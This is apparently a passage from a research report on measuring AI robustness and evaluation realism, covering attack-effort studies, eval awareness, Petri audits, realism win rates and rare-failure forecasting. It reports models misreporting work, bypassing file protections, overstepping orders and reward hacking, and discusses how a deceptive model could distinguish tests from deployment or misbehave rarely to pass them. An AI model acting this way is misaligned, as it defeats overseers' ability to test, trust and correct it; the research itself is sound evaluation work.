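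Their review of research is harder to dispute. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 concerned attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of these gave any cost in money, and none measured how much human work was involved. Attack papers usually counted queries to the system instead. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted theirs last. The winning attack may therefore have taken more time, even though it used fewer queries.

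The gap between research and practice seems to have persisted. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that most research on attacks still concerns inputs designed to fool a trained model, while practitioners worry most about model theft and tampering with training data. In network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the finding that there is no concrete evidence that real attackers use gradients, and argues that most defences against gradient-based attacks are expensive and achieve little.

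Gradient attacks usually require access to the model's parameters, which is one reason to doubt that they are realistic. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls attacks with full access unrealistic against most real systems, because companies guard those parameters closely. That is a fair assumption for a bank's fraud detector, but the same attack can be realistic against a language model whose parameters anyone can download.

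### Synthetic and natural changes

Defending against tiny adversarial changes to images might be worthwhile even if no attacker makes them, as long as the defense also helps with fog, odd angles and unfamiliar cameras. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested this with 204 classifiers in 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, such as added noise, simulated fog or small adversarial changes. Others used unaltered images from different sources, including the new ImageNet photographs that Recht and colleagues collected.

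A more accurate classifier usually does better on any test, so a high score on a new test does not by itself show robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve β to classifiers without special training, which predicts accuracy on the new test from accuracy on the original one. They defined a classifier's effective robustness as

ρ = accuracy on the new test − β(accuracy on the original test)

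Suppose a classifier scores 80% on the original test and 75% on the new one, and β predicts 68% on the new test for classifiers that score 80% on the original. Its effective robustness is seven points. Another classifier might score 90% on the original test and 76% on the new one, where β predicts 78%. Its effective robustness is minus two points, even though it scores higher than the first classifier on the new test.

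By this measure, robustness to synthetic changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. The main improvements on natural changes came instead from training some classifiers on larger and more varied collections of images, though the gains were only one or two points in the cases that Taori and colleagues single out.

Classifiers trained against small adversarial changes were also a partial exception. When the test took the worst of several nearly identical video frames, they showed an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one collection of videos and 4.9 on another. Their accuracy fell less from frame to frame, but the training had made them less accurate in general. Among networks of one common design, those trained this way scored on average 8.5 and 0.7 points lower on the worst frames of the two collections than the version without adversarial training.

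*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) restates the finding and reports that researchers have since relied on a variety of standard tests, such as common kinds of image damage, naturally blurred photographs and artistic renditions. It calls robustness to every possible corruption an ill-posed problem. Taori and colleagues tested natural variation and accept that adversarial examples matter for security, so defences against attackers may still be useful. But a developer can't cite a good score against small synthetic changes as evidence that a system will cope with unusual photographs from honest users.

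### How long people need to find a failure

The most direct way to measure the effort an attack takes is to pay people to attack a system and time them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did this with a filter for fiction. The filter was given three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and was supposed to reject the fourth if it introduced an injury to any character. Contractors wrote injuries that the filter missed, and the researchers then trained it on those examples and on automatic paraphrases of them (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). In a further round, the contractors had a tool that highlighted words that influenced the filter's output and suggested replacements.

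| | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals before and after don't overlap, with or without the tool. With the tool, they were 12 to 14 minutes before and 24 to 29 minutes after. Without it, they were 16 to 24 minutes before and 31 to 67 minutes after.

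Measuring how long people took to fool the filter revealed an improvement that the test on ordinary text could not have shown. Contractors labelled about 100,000 randomly sampled story excerpts for that test, and the best and worst versions of the filter differed by one missed injury.

How much the training helps depends on how long the attacker keeps trying. Suppose attackers with the tool find failures at a constant rate, so that the probability of success within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the average time to find one. The training would then reduce an attacker's chance of success within ten minutes from 54% to 32%, but within an hour only from 99% to 90%. It would therefore stop some casual attackers, but make little difference to anyone willing to spend several hours.

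The times are hard to apply elsewhere for two reasons. The attack-writing tool accepted an example once the filter's score for injury fell below 5%, whereas the test on ordinary text used a much stricter cutoff of about 0.2%. If the timed attacks used the looser cutoff, the times understate how long it would take to beat the strict filter. The strict filter also rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts, which is acceptable for a story generator because it can try again.

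The 26 minutes is an average for one group of contractors, and a more skilled group might find worse failures in the same time. The contractors' examples tended to be borderline, especially against the better-trained filters. Using the same tool, the researchers found more blatant failures, partly because they used different strategies.

### Training on imitations of human attacks

Human attacks are expensive to collect, so researchers would like to replace them with automatic ones. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, tested whether this works. In their main task, a model had to decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. In earlier research, people had written misleading examples in three rounds, each time against improved models.

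Sinha and colleagues started with a classifier trained on the first round. They added several kinds of artificial examples to its training data and measured its accuracy on the human attacks from all three rounds. Two of their methods for generating examples were trained on the first round to imitate human attacks. For comparison, they used the word-swapping programs TextFooler and BERT-Attack, and one of their own methods trained on ordinary examples instead of attacks.

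| Added training examples | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| Imitations of human attacks, first method | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Imitations of human attacks, second method | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |
| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Imitations of ordinary examples, second method | 33.9% | 33.7% | 33.5% |

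Imitating human attacks helped in every round, including the two that neither the classifier nor the imitator had seen. The word-swapping programs made the classifier much worse in the first round, somewhat worse in the second, and slightly more accurate in the third. Sinha and colleagues conclude that attacks which don't learn from human ones reduce robustness, but the third round doesn't support this.

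That rise may not mean much either. Guessing among three answers would score about 33%, and the original classifier did worse than that on the later rounds because people had written the examples to mislead similar models. A classifier that became more random would therefore appear to improve. The last row of the table may show this effect, since accuracy is about 33% or 34% in every round. The imitations of human attacks raised accuracy well above 33%, so their benefit is more convincing, although 40% accuracy is still poor.

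On a second task, detecting hate speech, the better method helped only slightly against later attacks. It raised the AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect sorting) from 0.78 to 0.80 in one round and from 0.77 to 0.79 in the next, and these gains are about the size of the standard errors.

It is also unclear what made an artificial attack realistic enough to help. TextFooler fooled the classifiers most often, and an automatic measure rated its examples as more similar to the second round of human attacks than the first imitation method's examples. Yet TextFooler's examples were much less useful for training. Neither similarity nor success rate reliably predicted which attacks would prepare a classifier for human attackers.

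The largest gap in the study is that nobody wrote new attacks against the retrained classifiers. The later human attacks had been written against other models, so their writers couldn't adapt to the new training. The results show that imitation helps against later attacks of a similar kind, but not how long a new group of people would need to find a way around it. Redwood's study measured that time, but for a much narrower task.

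### The misuse actors in the EU's code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also ties testing to what attackers can do. This safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI applies to the most capable models, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. An appendix on testing requires companies that sign to at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the scenario they are assessing. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools. Tests must also match the way people are expected to use the model. A separate provision requires companies to test their safeguards under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks.

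The appendix leaves most of its threat model unspecified. It doesn't state the misuse actors' budget, skills or numbers, so each company has to decide these for each scenario. Two companies could both follow the text while one tests against a curious student and the other against a well-funded criminal group.

The code does define one attacker precisely, but for the purpose of securing the company itself, including against theft of the model. Its glossary describes "non-state external threats" as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with existing attack infrastructure but no prior access to the target. The code does not specify that tests of misuse should assume the same attacker.

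The code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks. A team of five would put in 100 working days over that period, much less than the 650 or so that ten attackers would put in over three months. Testers can be as skilled as attackers but have less time, so it would help if companies stated how much time their testers had.

### Unknown budgets, wide sets and honest accidents

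Any stated budget is partly a guess, because nobody knows how much criminals will spend attacking a new product, and the cost of a given attack falls as computing gets cheaper and AI does more of the work. Researchers disagree about how to respond. Nasr and colleagues argue that tests should assume plenty of computing power, because the aim is to learn whether a defence works at all. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that any attack succeeds with enough resources, so a defence only has to make attacks too expensive. In their view, a defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge still has value.

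Testers can avoid part of this dispute by reporting the probability of success at several budgets. Readers can then look at the budgets of the attackers they expect, whether students or organised crime. Redwood's results suggest how this might work. If an attacker's time is worth €30 an hour, the training raised the average cost of finding a failure from €6.50 to €13 for attackers with the tool. That increase would deter an attacker who values a failure at €10, but not one who values it at €100. Both sides could accept that description, although they might disagree about whether to call the result robust.

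The set of possible inputs can also be too wide for any system to pass. A chatbot can receive any text that fits in the input box, and some text will almost certainly cause a failure. A pass-or-fail verdict would then be useless, but measuring the effort an attack takes can still distinguish a system that fails after 13 minutes from one that fails after 13 months. Developers can also narrow the set by changing the product. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social media site could ban someone after their first attempt to upload a forbidden image, which limits how much an attacker can learn. A restriction that exists only in the test doesn't limit real attackers, so results obtained under a perplexity limit, for example, are of little use for predicting real attacks unless the product enforces that limit.

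The most serious gap in this definition is that it leaves out people who aren't attacking the system. An attacker needs only one failure that is easy to trigger, so a test that searches for one can stop long before it finds the failures that honest users meet. In the invented log, most failures came from odd but honest requests, so a developer who fixed only the failures caused by crafted attacks would leave almost all the failures in place.

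Fixing failures that honest users encounter can also make attacks harder. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples of people fooling a phone app that recognises hot dogs, and some had just photographed ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone. Anyone who notices that a system fails on a certain kind of innocent input can send that kind of input on purpose if they benefit from the failure.

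## Realistic as indistinguishable from real use to the tested model

In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and to limit their pollution fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Making the test look more like normal driving to an engineer would have helped only if the software also failed to recognise it as a test.

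A language model can do something similar without anyone programming it to. Some models write in their reasoning that a scenario is probably a test. If they then behave better than they otherwise would, the measured failure rate will be too low, even if the inputs appear as often as they do in real logs and every human reader finds them plausible. Realism in this sense depends on whether the tested model can tell the input from real use.

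*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that a model's covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed its awareness of being tested, and decreased when they added it.

Suspicion can also make a model look worse. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote in its reasoning that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. A model may also doubt its surroundings without concluding that anyone is testing its conduct. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that most models considered, in a majority of runs, whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. All but one of the models stated that the services were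 real more often than they stated that the services were simulated, and many runs contained both statements. A model that thinks a server is fake might attack it because it believes nobody would be harmed.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that telling models their users were real failed to convince them. Models given no instructions were about as likely to say they were in a test as models told their users were real, or more likely.

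### How Petri builds a test

Much of the work on this kind of realism uses Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. The tester writes a short seed instruction, such as "see whether a coding agent tampers with a script that will shut it down". A model called the auditor turns this into a scenario by writing the system prompt, defining the tools and playing the user. When the tested model, called the target, calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point and try another approach. A third model then judges the target's behaviour.

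No real files or people are involved, so the target can't do any damage. But the auditor has to invent everything, and it makes mistakes. It might give the target a suspiciously convenient tool or return a file listing that contradicts an earlier one.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter, a model that checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. Anthropic also rewrote many seed instructions with more concrete detail. Together, the two changes reduced the rate of stated test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the filter alone and 21.7% for the new instructions alone.

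As a side effect, opportunities to misbehave now came later and among mundane material, and some targets missed them. Several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but after reading the transcripts, Anthropic found that they had probably not noticed the opportunities. A fall in misbehaviour after a test becomes more realistic could therefore mean either that the model behaves better or that it missed the chance to misbehave.

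### The realism win rate

Counting how often a model mentions a test misses any model that recognises one without writing so. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, use comparisons instead. They show a judge model one test transcript and one real transcript, tell it that exactly one comes from a test, and ask which is more realistic. They repeat this with N real transcripts:

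realism win rate = (pairs in which the judge picks the test transcript as more realistic) / N

A rate of 0% means the judge identified the test every time, and guessing would give 50%. The judge is often another copy of the target. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats spontaneous mentions of a test as a lower bound on awareness, and this rate as closer to an upper bound because the judge is told what to look for.

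Tests can fool a model more than 50% of the time and still be distinguishable from real use. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, judged ordinary Petri transcripts more realistic than real ones 66% of the time, and transcripts from an improved method 83% of the time. Reversing Haiku's answers would have picked out the test in 83% of the pairs that used the improved method.

### Real code and invented emergencies

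Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. They tested this setup on five scenarios about reward hacking, here meaning cheating to pass code tests. In each, the user asked the target to fix a bug without changing the tests, but one test was impossible to pass. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, target and judge. The real transcripts came from Kissane's own coding sessions.

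With 50 audits per method, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. In a related scenario, the judge flagged the test as "too clean" much less often. It flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a real codebase gives the auditor more to keep track of.

The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. Sonnet 4.5 may cheat about equally often whether or not it suspects a test, in which case the cruder test would already have been a fair measure of cheating. *A framework for eval awareness* points out that an evaluation needs to produce the same behaviour as deployment, which is a separate question from whether the model is aware of the test. Alternatively, the improved tests may still have been too easy to recognise, since the judge identified them in two-thirds of pairs. Kissane and colleagues mention that a model might change its behaviour only when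 it is at least 99% sure where it is.

The library helped much less in a scenario where the target learns that a new version will replace it and has a chance to prevent its shutdown. The win rate stayed near 0% with the library alone. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, explain this kind of result by separating the environment from the task. A tester can fix a fault in the environment, such as a fake-looking error message, but a task that asks a model to help retrain itself stays unusual however convincing the files are. Souly and colleagues copied the prompts and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to recreate ordinary tasks that their own staff had given it. The best of the three models tested on this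 identified the recreation in only 62% of pairs. When the task instead offered an opportunity to sabotage safety research, all of the models recognised the tests more easily, and they often cited the high stakes in their reasoning.

### Real conversations that look like tests

Kissane and colleagues also had the judge compare real transcripts with each other, some from coding sessions and others from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Sonnet 4.5 consistently rated the harmful WildChat conversations as the least realistic. Conversations with users in unusual or vulnerable situations came next, and coding sessions were rated the most realistic. All the transcripts were real, so the judge was partly detecting harm and strangeness. There were only ten transcripts of each kind, and the pattern was weaker when Gemini 3 Pro was the judge.

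This isn't necessarily a mistake by the judge. For any kind of input x,

odds that x is a test = (number of tests containing x) / (number of real uses containing x)

Suppose testers run 10,000 shutdown scenarios a year, and 100 real agents face a similar situation. Even if the tests matched real use in every detail, a well-informed model would put the odds at 100 to 1 that any given shutdown is a test. If it therefore treated every shutdown as a test, it would almost always be right, but it would be wrong in all 100 real cases.

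A tester who keeps only the inputs that the tested model classifies as realistic could therefore discard real dangerous ones. Suppose a developer replays 10,000 real conversations, 100 of them harmful, and the new model fails on 5% of the harmful ones and 0.01% of the others. That is about six failures, a rate of 0.06%. If a realism filter keeps 95% of the ordinary conversations but only 40% of the harmful ones, about three failures remain among 9,445 conversations, so filtering out real conversations halves the measured failure rate to 0.03%.

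The judge's suspicion may not matter much in practice. When Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 simply answered the opening messages of harmful WildChat conversations, they mentioned a possible test only about 1% of the time. Souly and colleagues add that if a task makes a model suspicious in a test, the same task should also make it suspicious in real use, so the test may still represent that use fairly. This is a good reason to keep a real harmful conversation that looks like a test, but it helps less with the shutdown scenario, which may have no real cases yet for comparison.

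A simple precaution is to pair each test transcript with a similar transcript from real use. If both contain a harmful request, for example, the judge can't use the harm to pick out the test.

### What more realistic tests brought out

Ahlqvist and colleagues used the target's own judgements of realism to improve the tests. Before each of its turns, the auditor drafts four possible actions. A copy of the target criticises each draft and suggests what would make it more like real use, and the auditor revises it. Another copy then chooses between the old and new versions. After two rounds, the four drafts are compared in pairs until one is left, which the auditor uses to continue the audit.

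They ran almost 150 scenarios on each of four models. Two judge models scored how concerning the target's behaviour was.

| Target | Win rate before | Win rate after | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

Even after the improvement, the models identified the test in 74% to 94% of pairs. But the tests had changed enough to reveal different kinds of misbehaviour.

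Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests more often when they looked like routine work. In one scenario, it was the shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. In the original test, this was explicit and the user asked for MDMA. Sonnet refused nine times. In the more realistic version, the system prompt read like ordinary shop software and the user wrote like a customer who had had trouble with a scammer. Sonnet searched the listings, returned a ranked table of sellers, and objected only a turn later. The number of Sonnet transcripts with serious behaviour of this general kind rose from 4 to 19.

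For Opus 4.8, much of the increase came from false reports in long tasks. For example, it told a company director that a notice had gone to two people, although it had no email tool and had only written a file. Most of the original tests were too short for this to happen.

GPT-5.5's score had come largely from drastic actions nobody had asked for. In one original test, it monitored emissions at a power station, found evidence of false reports to the regulator, and sent an outside alert against a manager's orders. In the realistic version, emissions stayed within the permitted limit and the manager was available, so it used the approved channel. Transcripts in which GPT-5.5 took serious action on its own initiative fell from 13 to 5.

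These results don't isolate the effect of awareness. For every target, the realistic tests were also longer, less blunt and slower to reach the harmful request, and any of these differences could change a model's behaviour even without test awareness. GPT-5.5's score probably fell partly because the new tests seldom put it in the situations where it used to misbehave. Its criticisms also tended to steer the auditor away from the assigned scenario, although its score fell by a similar amount in the tests that stayed on topic.

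Greater realism doesn't always reveal more misbehaviour. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite Gram, a similar tool for testing Gemini agents. Its developers found that measured sabotage fell almost to zero when they made environments more realistic and nudged the agents less to misbehave. Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried using extra computation for longer audits with several branches. The worst branch showed more concerning behaviour than the refined tests but looked less realistic. They recommend longer audits for finding as much misbehaviour as possible in current models, which rarely seem to adapt to tests. If a tester fears that the model is adapting, they recommend refinement.

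In another experiment, they ran the target inside a real coding product and had the auditor supply only the messages and tool results. For coding scenarios, this raised the win rate from 9% to 21% on Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% on GPT-5.5. They then recreated 50 ordinary coding sessions and compared each recreation with its original, so that an unusual task could not reveal the test. On Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither method alone reached 20%. Souly and colleagues found near-chance accuracy in a similar comparison with older models. Newer models may be better at noticing flaws in a simulated environment, though the set-ups also differ.

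### Continuing a real session

If invented environments are easy to recognise, a tester can start from a real one. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took real coding sessions from SWE-chat, the public collection of work with coding agents. A model chose a natural place to cut each session, and an auditor continued it for up to three exchanges. The auditor steered each session towards one of three situations: a file the agent wasn't allowed to edit, a colleague's password within reach, or a user who only asked questions.

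A judge compared 90 of these continuations with 30 other real sessions. Ten of the 30 contained misbehaviour by the agent, so that misbehaviour alone would not mark a transcript as a test. The continuations had a win rate of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the real sessions they came from and 0.29 for scenarios the auditor invented from scratch.

Including the rate for real sessions is a clear improvement on using 50% as the standard, because it shows how this judge rates real material of the same kind. A continuation needs only to match that rate.

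The near tie is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. First, the judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was also the auditor and was not one of the tested models. It may be lenient, since it gave wholly invented scenarios 29%, while the newer Claude and GPT models gave ordinary Petri tests between 1% and 10%. Second, each continuation included the real beginning, so the judge could have been responding mostly to that. Differences between the ten source sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in win rates. A stricter comparison would show the judge only the new part, next to the real session's ending.

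The tested models, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, had another possible clue that they were being tested. Claude had written the agent's side of every session, so a tested model might have noticed that the earlier replies weren't its own. Lim and Neo did not measure whether this happened. They did check for stated suspicion and found five uncertain cases in 900 continuations, compared with one in 100 real sessions.

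The method still produced useful findings. All three models got around the file's write protection in 87% to 94% of audits. When the project's instructions explicitly prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely, while Kimi K3 still did it in 13 of 100 audits. The first result alone might have meant that the models mistook the protection for a fault, but in those 13 audits Kimi K3 had been told that it wasn't one.

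### The order of the transcripts

All these win rates depend on a model comparing two transcripts fairly, but Menon reported in August 2026 that the order in which the judge reads them makes a large difference. The study compared ten Petri transcripts with ten WildChat conversations in both orders, and judges found the test transcript more realistic when it came second. The win rate shifted by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5. When the test transcript came first in one pair, Sonnet wrote that it "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation", but when it came second, Sonnet described it as genuine research.

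Suppose a test has a true average of 35% and the order of presentation shifts the result by 40 points. A tester who always showed the test first would report 15%, while one who always showed it second would report 55% and might conclude that it was indistinguishable from real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues used both orders equally often, which cancels the bias in the average. Kissane and colleagues used Sonnet 4.5, the more biased judge. A fixed order would have distorted the level of their win rates, but it probably wouldn't explain a 28-point rise between two methods that the same judge compared in the same way.

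Even with the order balanced, the results also depended on whether the judges saw transcripts alone or in pairs. When Menon asked them to rate each transcript alone, from 0 to 10, no test transcript had a higher average rating than any real one, which implies a win rate of 0%. In pairs, the same judges gave the test transcripts win rates of 28% to 45% (Sonnet 4.5) and 4.4% to 7% (Opus 4.5).

A model under test sees only its own situation, which is a reason to trust ratings of single transcripts more than comparisons between transcripts. But Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests when it saw them alone, and that its ratings clustered around a few values. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that the judge's preferences between transcripts were sometimes circular, which can't happen if the judge ranks them by a single quality, realism.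 Neither method reproduces the position of a model that is busy with a task and hasn't been asked whether it is a test.

Win rates are therefore more reliable for comparing two versions of a test than for showing that a test is realistic enough. When Ahlqvist and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 judge each other's coding tests, the win rates changed, but the version with both improvements still ranked first.

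### Safe tests and dangerous deployments

There may be a limit to how far this work can go. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that a test of an untrusted model has to restrict the harm it can do, while a useful deployment has to give it some power to affect the world. A sufficiently capable model could look for this difference. For example, it could write a message to a public blockchain and check that the message appeared, which would be very hard to fake.

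*Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness* describes a model with harmful aims that behaves well by default and misbehaves only when it is confident that a situation is real. Such a model could pass every test without recognising any of them as tests. If it could be confident in just 1% of high-stakes situations, it would still have opportunities to do harm.

The same difference makes awareness hard to measure. To check whether a model can tell tests from dangerous real use, a developer would need to observe it in dangerous real use, but the developer is relying on the tests to show that such use is safe.

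One proposed way around this is to build an imitation test and an imitation deployment that are easier to tell apart than the real pair, and show that the model can't tell even these apart. The developer then has to be sure that the real pair is harder, and an overlooked detail could make it easier, such as a test suite in which no date is later than the current year. Another proposal is to run a series of tests from obvious to subtle and find the point where the model stops noticing that it is being tested, but a deceptive model could pretend to stop. Replaying real sessions from an earlier model, as OpenAI's Deployment Simulation does, avoids many artificial details. But the earlier model may never have had the capabilities that make the new one dangerous.

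The most developed reply comes from *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift*, which proposes putting trusted human experts in both test and real-use settings, including some with real internet access and computing clusters, and asking them to work out which is which. The developer would also train a classifier on records of their attempts, because language models can pick up clues in text that people miss. If neither the experts nor the classifier could tell the settings apart, an AI of roughly human ability probably couldn't either.

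This would be much stronger evidence than a model's own answers, because the experts have no reason to hide what they notice. But it would be expensive, and its proposers acknowledge that a model might use its skill with subtle clues to decide where to look, while the classifier is limited to what the experts found. People were better than models at spotting tests in Needham and colleagues' 2025 study, but newer models may have caught up.

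A commenter on the proposal objected that the model can wait for the most convincing situation it ever meets. If one real session in a million is unmistakably real, experts who examined 1,000 sessions would have a 99.9% chance of seeing none of these, while a deployment of a billion sessions would contain about 1,000 of them.

Even if a model could not tell tests from real use, it could still evade detection by misbehaving rarely and at random. A model that misbehaved once in 10,000 interactions on average would have about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests, and would then misbehave about 100 times in every million real interactions. It would need to do this without revealing the plan in its reasoning, which seems difficult for now.

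These arguments are about models that deliberately hide harmful aims. They are a good reason not to treat a clean result as proof that a highly capable model is safe, but failures found by realistic tests still count. Sonnet 4.6 listed the drug sellers, for example, and a developer should respond in much the same way whether or not the model suspected a test.

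## Whether ordinary inputs can reveal rare failures

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations happens many times a day on the largest services, but it has only about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million (1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095). OpenAI typically forecasts failure rates to within a factor of about 1.5 by replaying old conversations, but a replay of a million conversations would usually miss this failure.

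Some researchers stop sampling and search for inputs that cause the failure. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare for any user to encounter, and can miss common ones if it covers the wrong inputs. They propose sampling from the expected distribution but learning more from each input.

### Forecasting from the ten highest scores

A test that samples one answer per query records only whether the model failed. The elicitation probability also shows how close it came, and Jones and colleagues use this to forecast failures that the test never produced:

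1. Draw a set of test queries and measure the elicitation probability p of each one.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p. For example, probabilities of 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.5 give scores of about −2.2, −1.5 and 0.4.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one note the share of test queries that score at least as high. Among 1,000 queries, this share is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 1/100 for the tenth highest. Fit a straight line through the ten points: log(share) = aψ + b, where a is negative because high scores are rarer.
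4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use. This gives ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
5. Convert the result back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)). This is the forecast for the worst of the n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about the largest values in large samples. For many kinds of data, the largest value follows one of three families of distributions. In one, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line once the scores are high enough. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to this family, partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve during training.

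A straight line in these units means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 queries will elicit a failure about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have produced no failures.

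### How accurate the forecasts were

Most of the experiments used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, Jones and colleagues usually calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, instead of sampling answers. They also ran a smaller experiment with sampled answers, and another in which models with different system prompts answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting a shutdown. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

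The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Setting | Quantity forecast | Ten highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, 10,000 to 90,000 queries | Probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, keyword probabilities | Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, 10,000 to 500,000 queries | Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
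| Misuse, sampled answers, up to 10,000 queries | Probability for the worst query | 0.17 | Too little data |
| Multiple-choice questions | Probability for the worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Multiple-choice questions | Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned answer | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The best-known figure is that 86% of misuse forecasts for 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true risk. For the worst query over the whole range of settings in the first row, the figure was 72%. A developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will fall in the remaining 28%. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describe the same forecasts, those 28% must have been off by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more on average.

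The very small errors in the table are limited evidence of the method's accuracy, because a probability that is already high has little room to rise and even a crude forecast will be close. For the multiple-choice questions on which no system prompt in the test produced a probability above 0.5, the method's average error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the bell curve. The result for sampled answers is more convincing, because assuming that the worst query in the test would remain the worst gave an error of 0.47. In the first misuse setting, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

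### What the forecasts assume

All these results depend on the test queries and later queries coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by randomly splitting one set of queries, so their accuracy figures measure only the effect of having more queries. They suggest that developers could meet this condition by using past traffic or a small trial release, but concede that attackers may adapt and users may find new uses for a model.

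For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual training to refuse wrote 100,000 queries from a single set of instructions. These queries are probably much more uniform than real traffic, which comes from students, professionals, people with unusual dialects and attackers. A curve that is smooth for one model's queries may not be smooth for real traffic.

The invented log of a million requests shows how a forecast could go wrong. Suppose each request's elicitation probability equals the failure rate for its kind. A sample of 1,000 requests would contain about ten odd but honest ones, on which the system fails 1% of the time, and these would supply nearly all of the ten highest scores. The forecast for the worst of a million requests would therefore stay near 1%. The true figure is 40%, because the log also contains ten crafted attacks. A sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance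 of missing them all.

Another concern is how far the forecasts extrapolate. The largest covered about a thousand times as many queries as the tests, whereas a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion covers a million times as many. Jones and colleagues expect their method to extend that far, but they couldn't check because measuring the actual results would have been too expensive.

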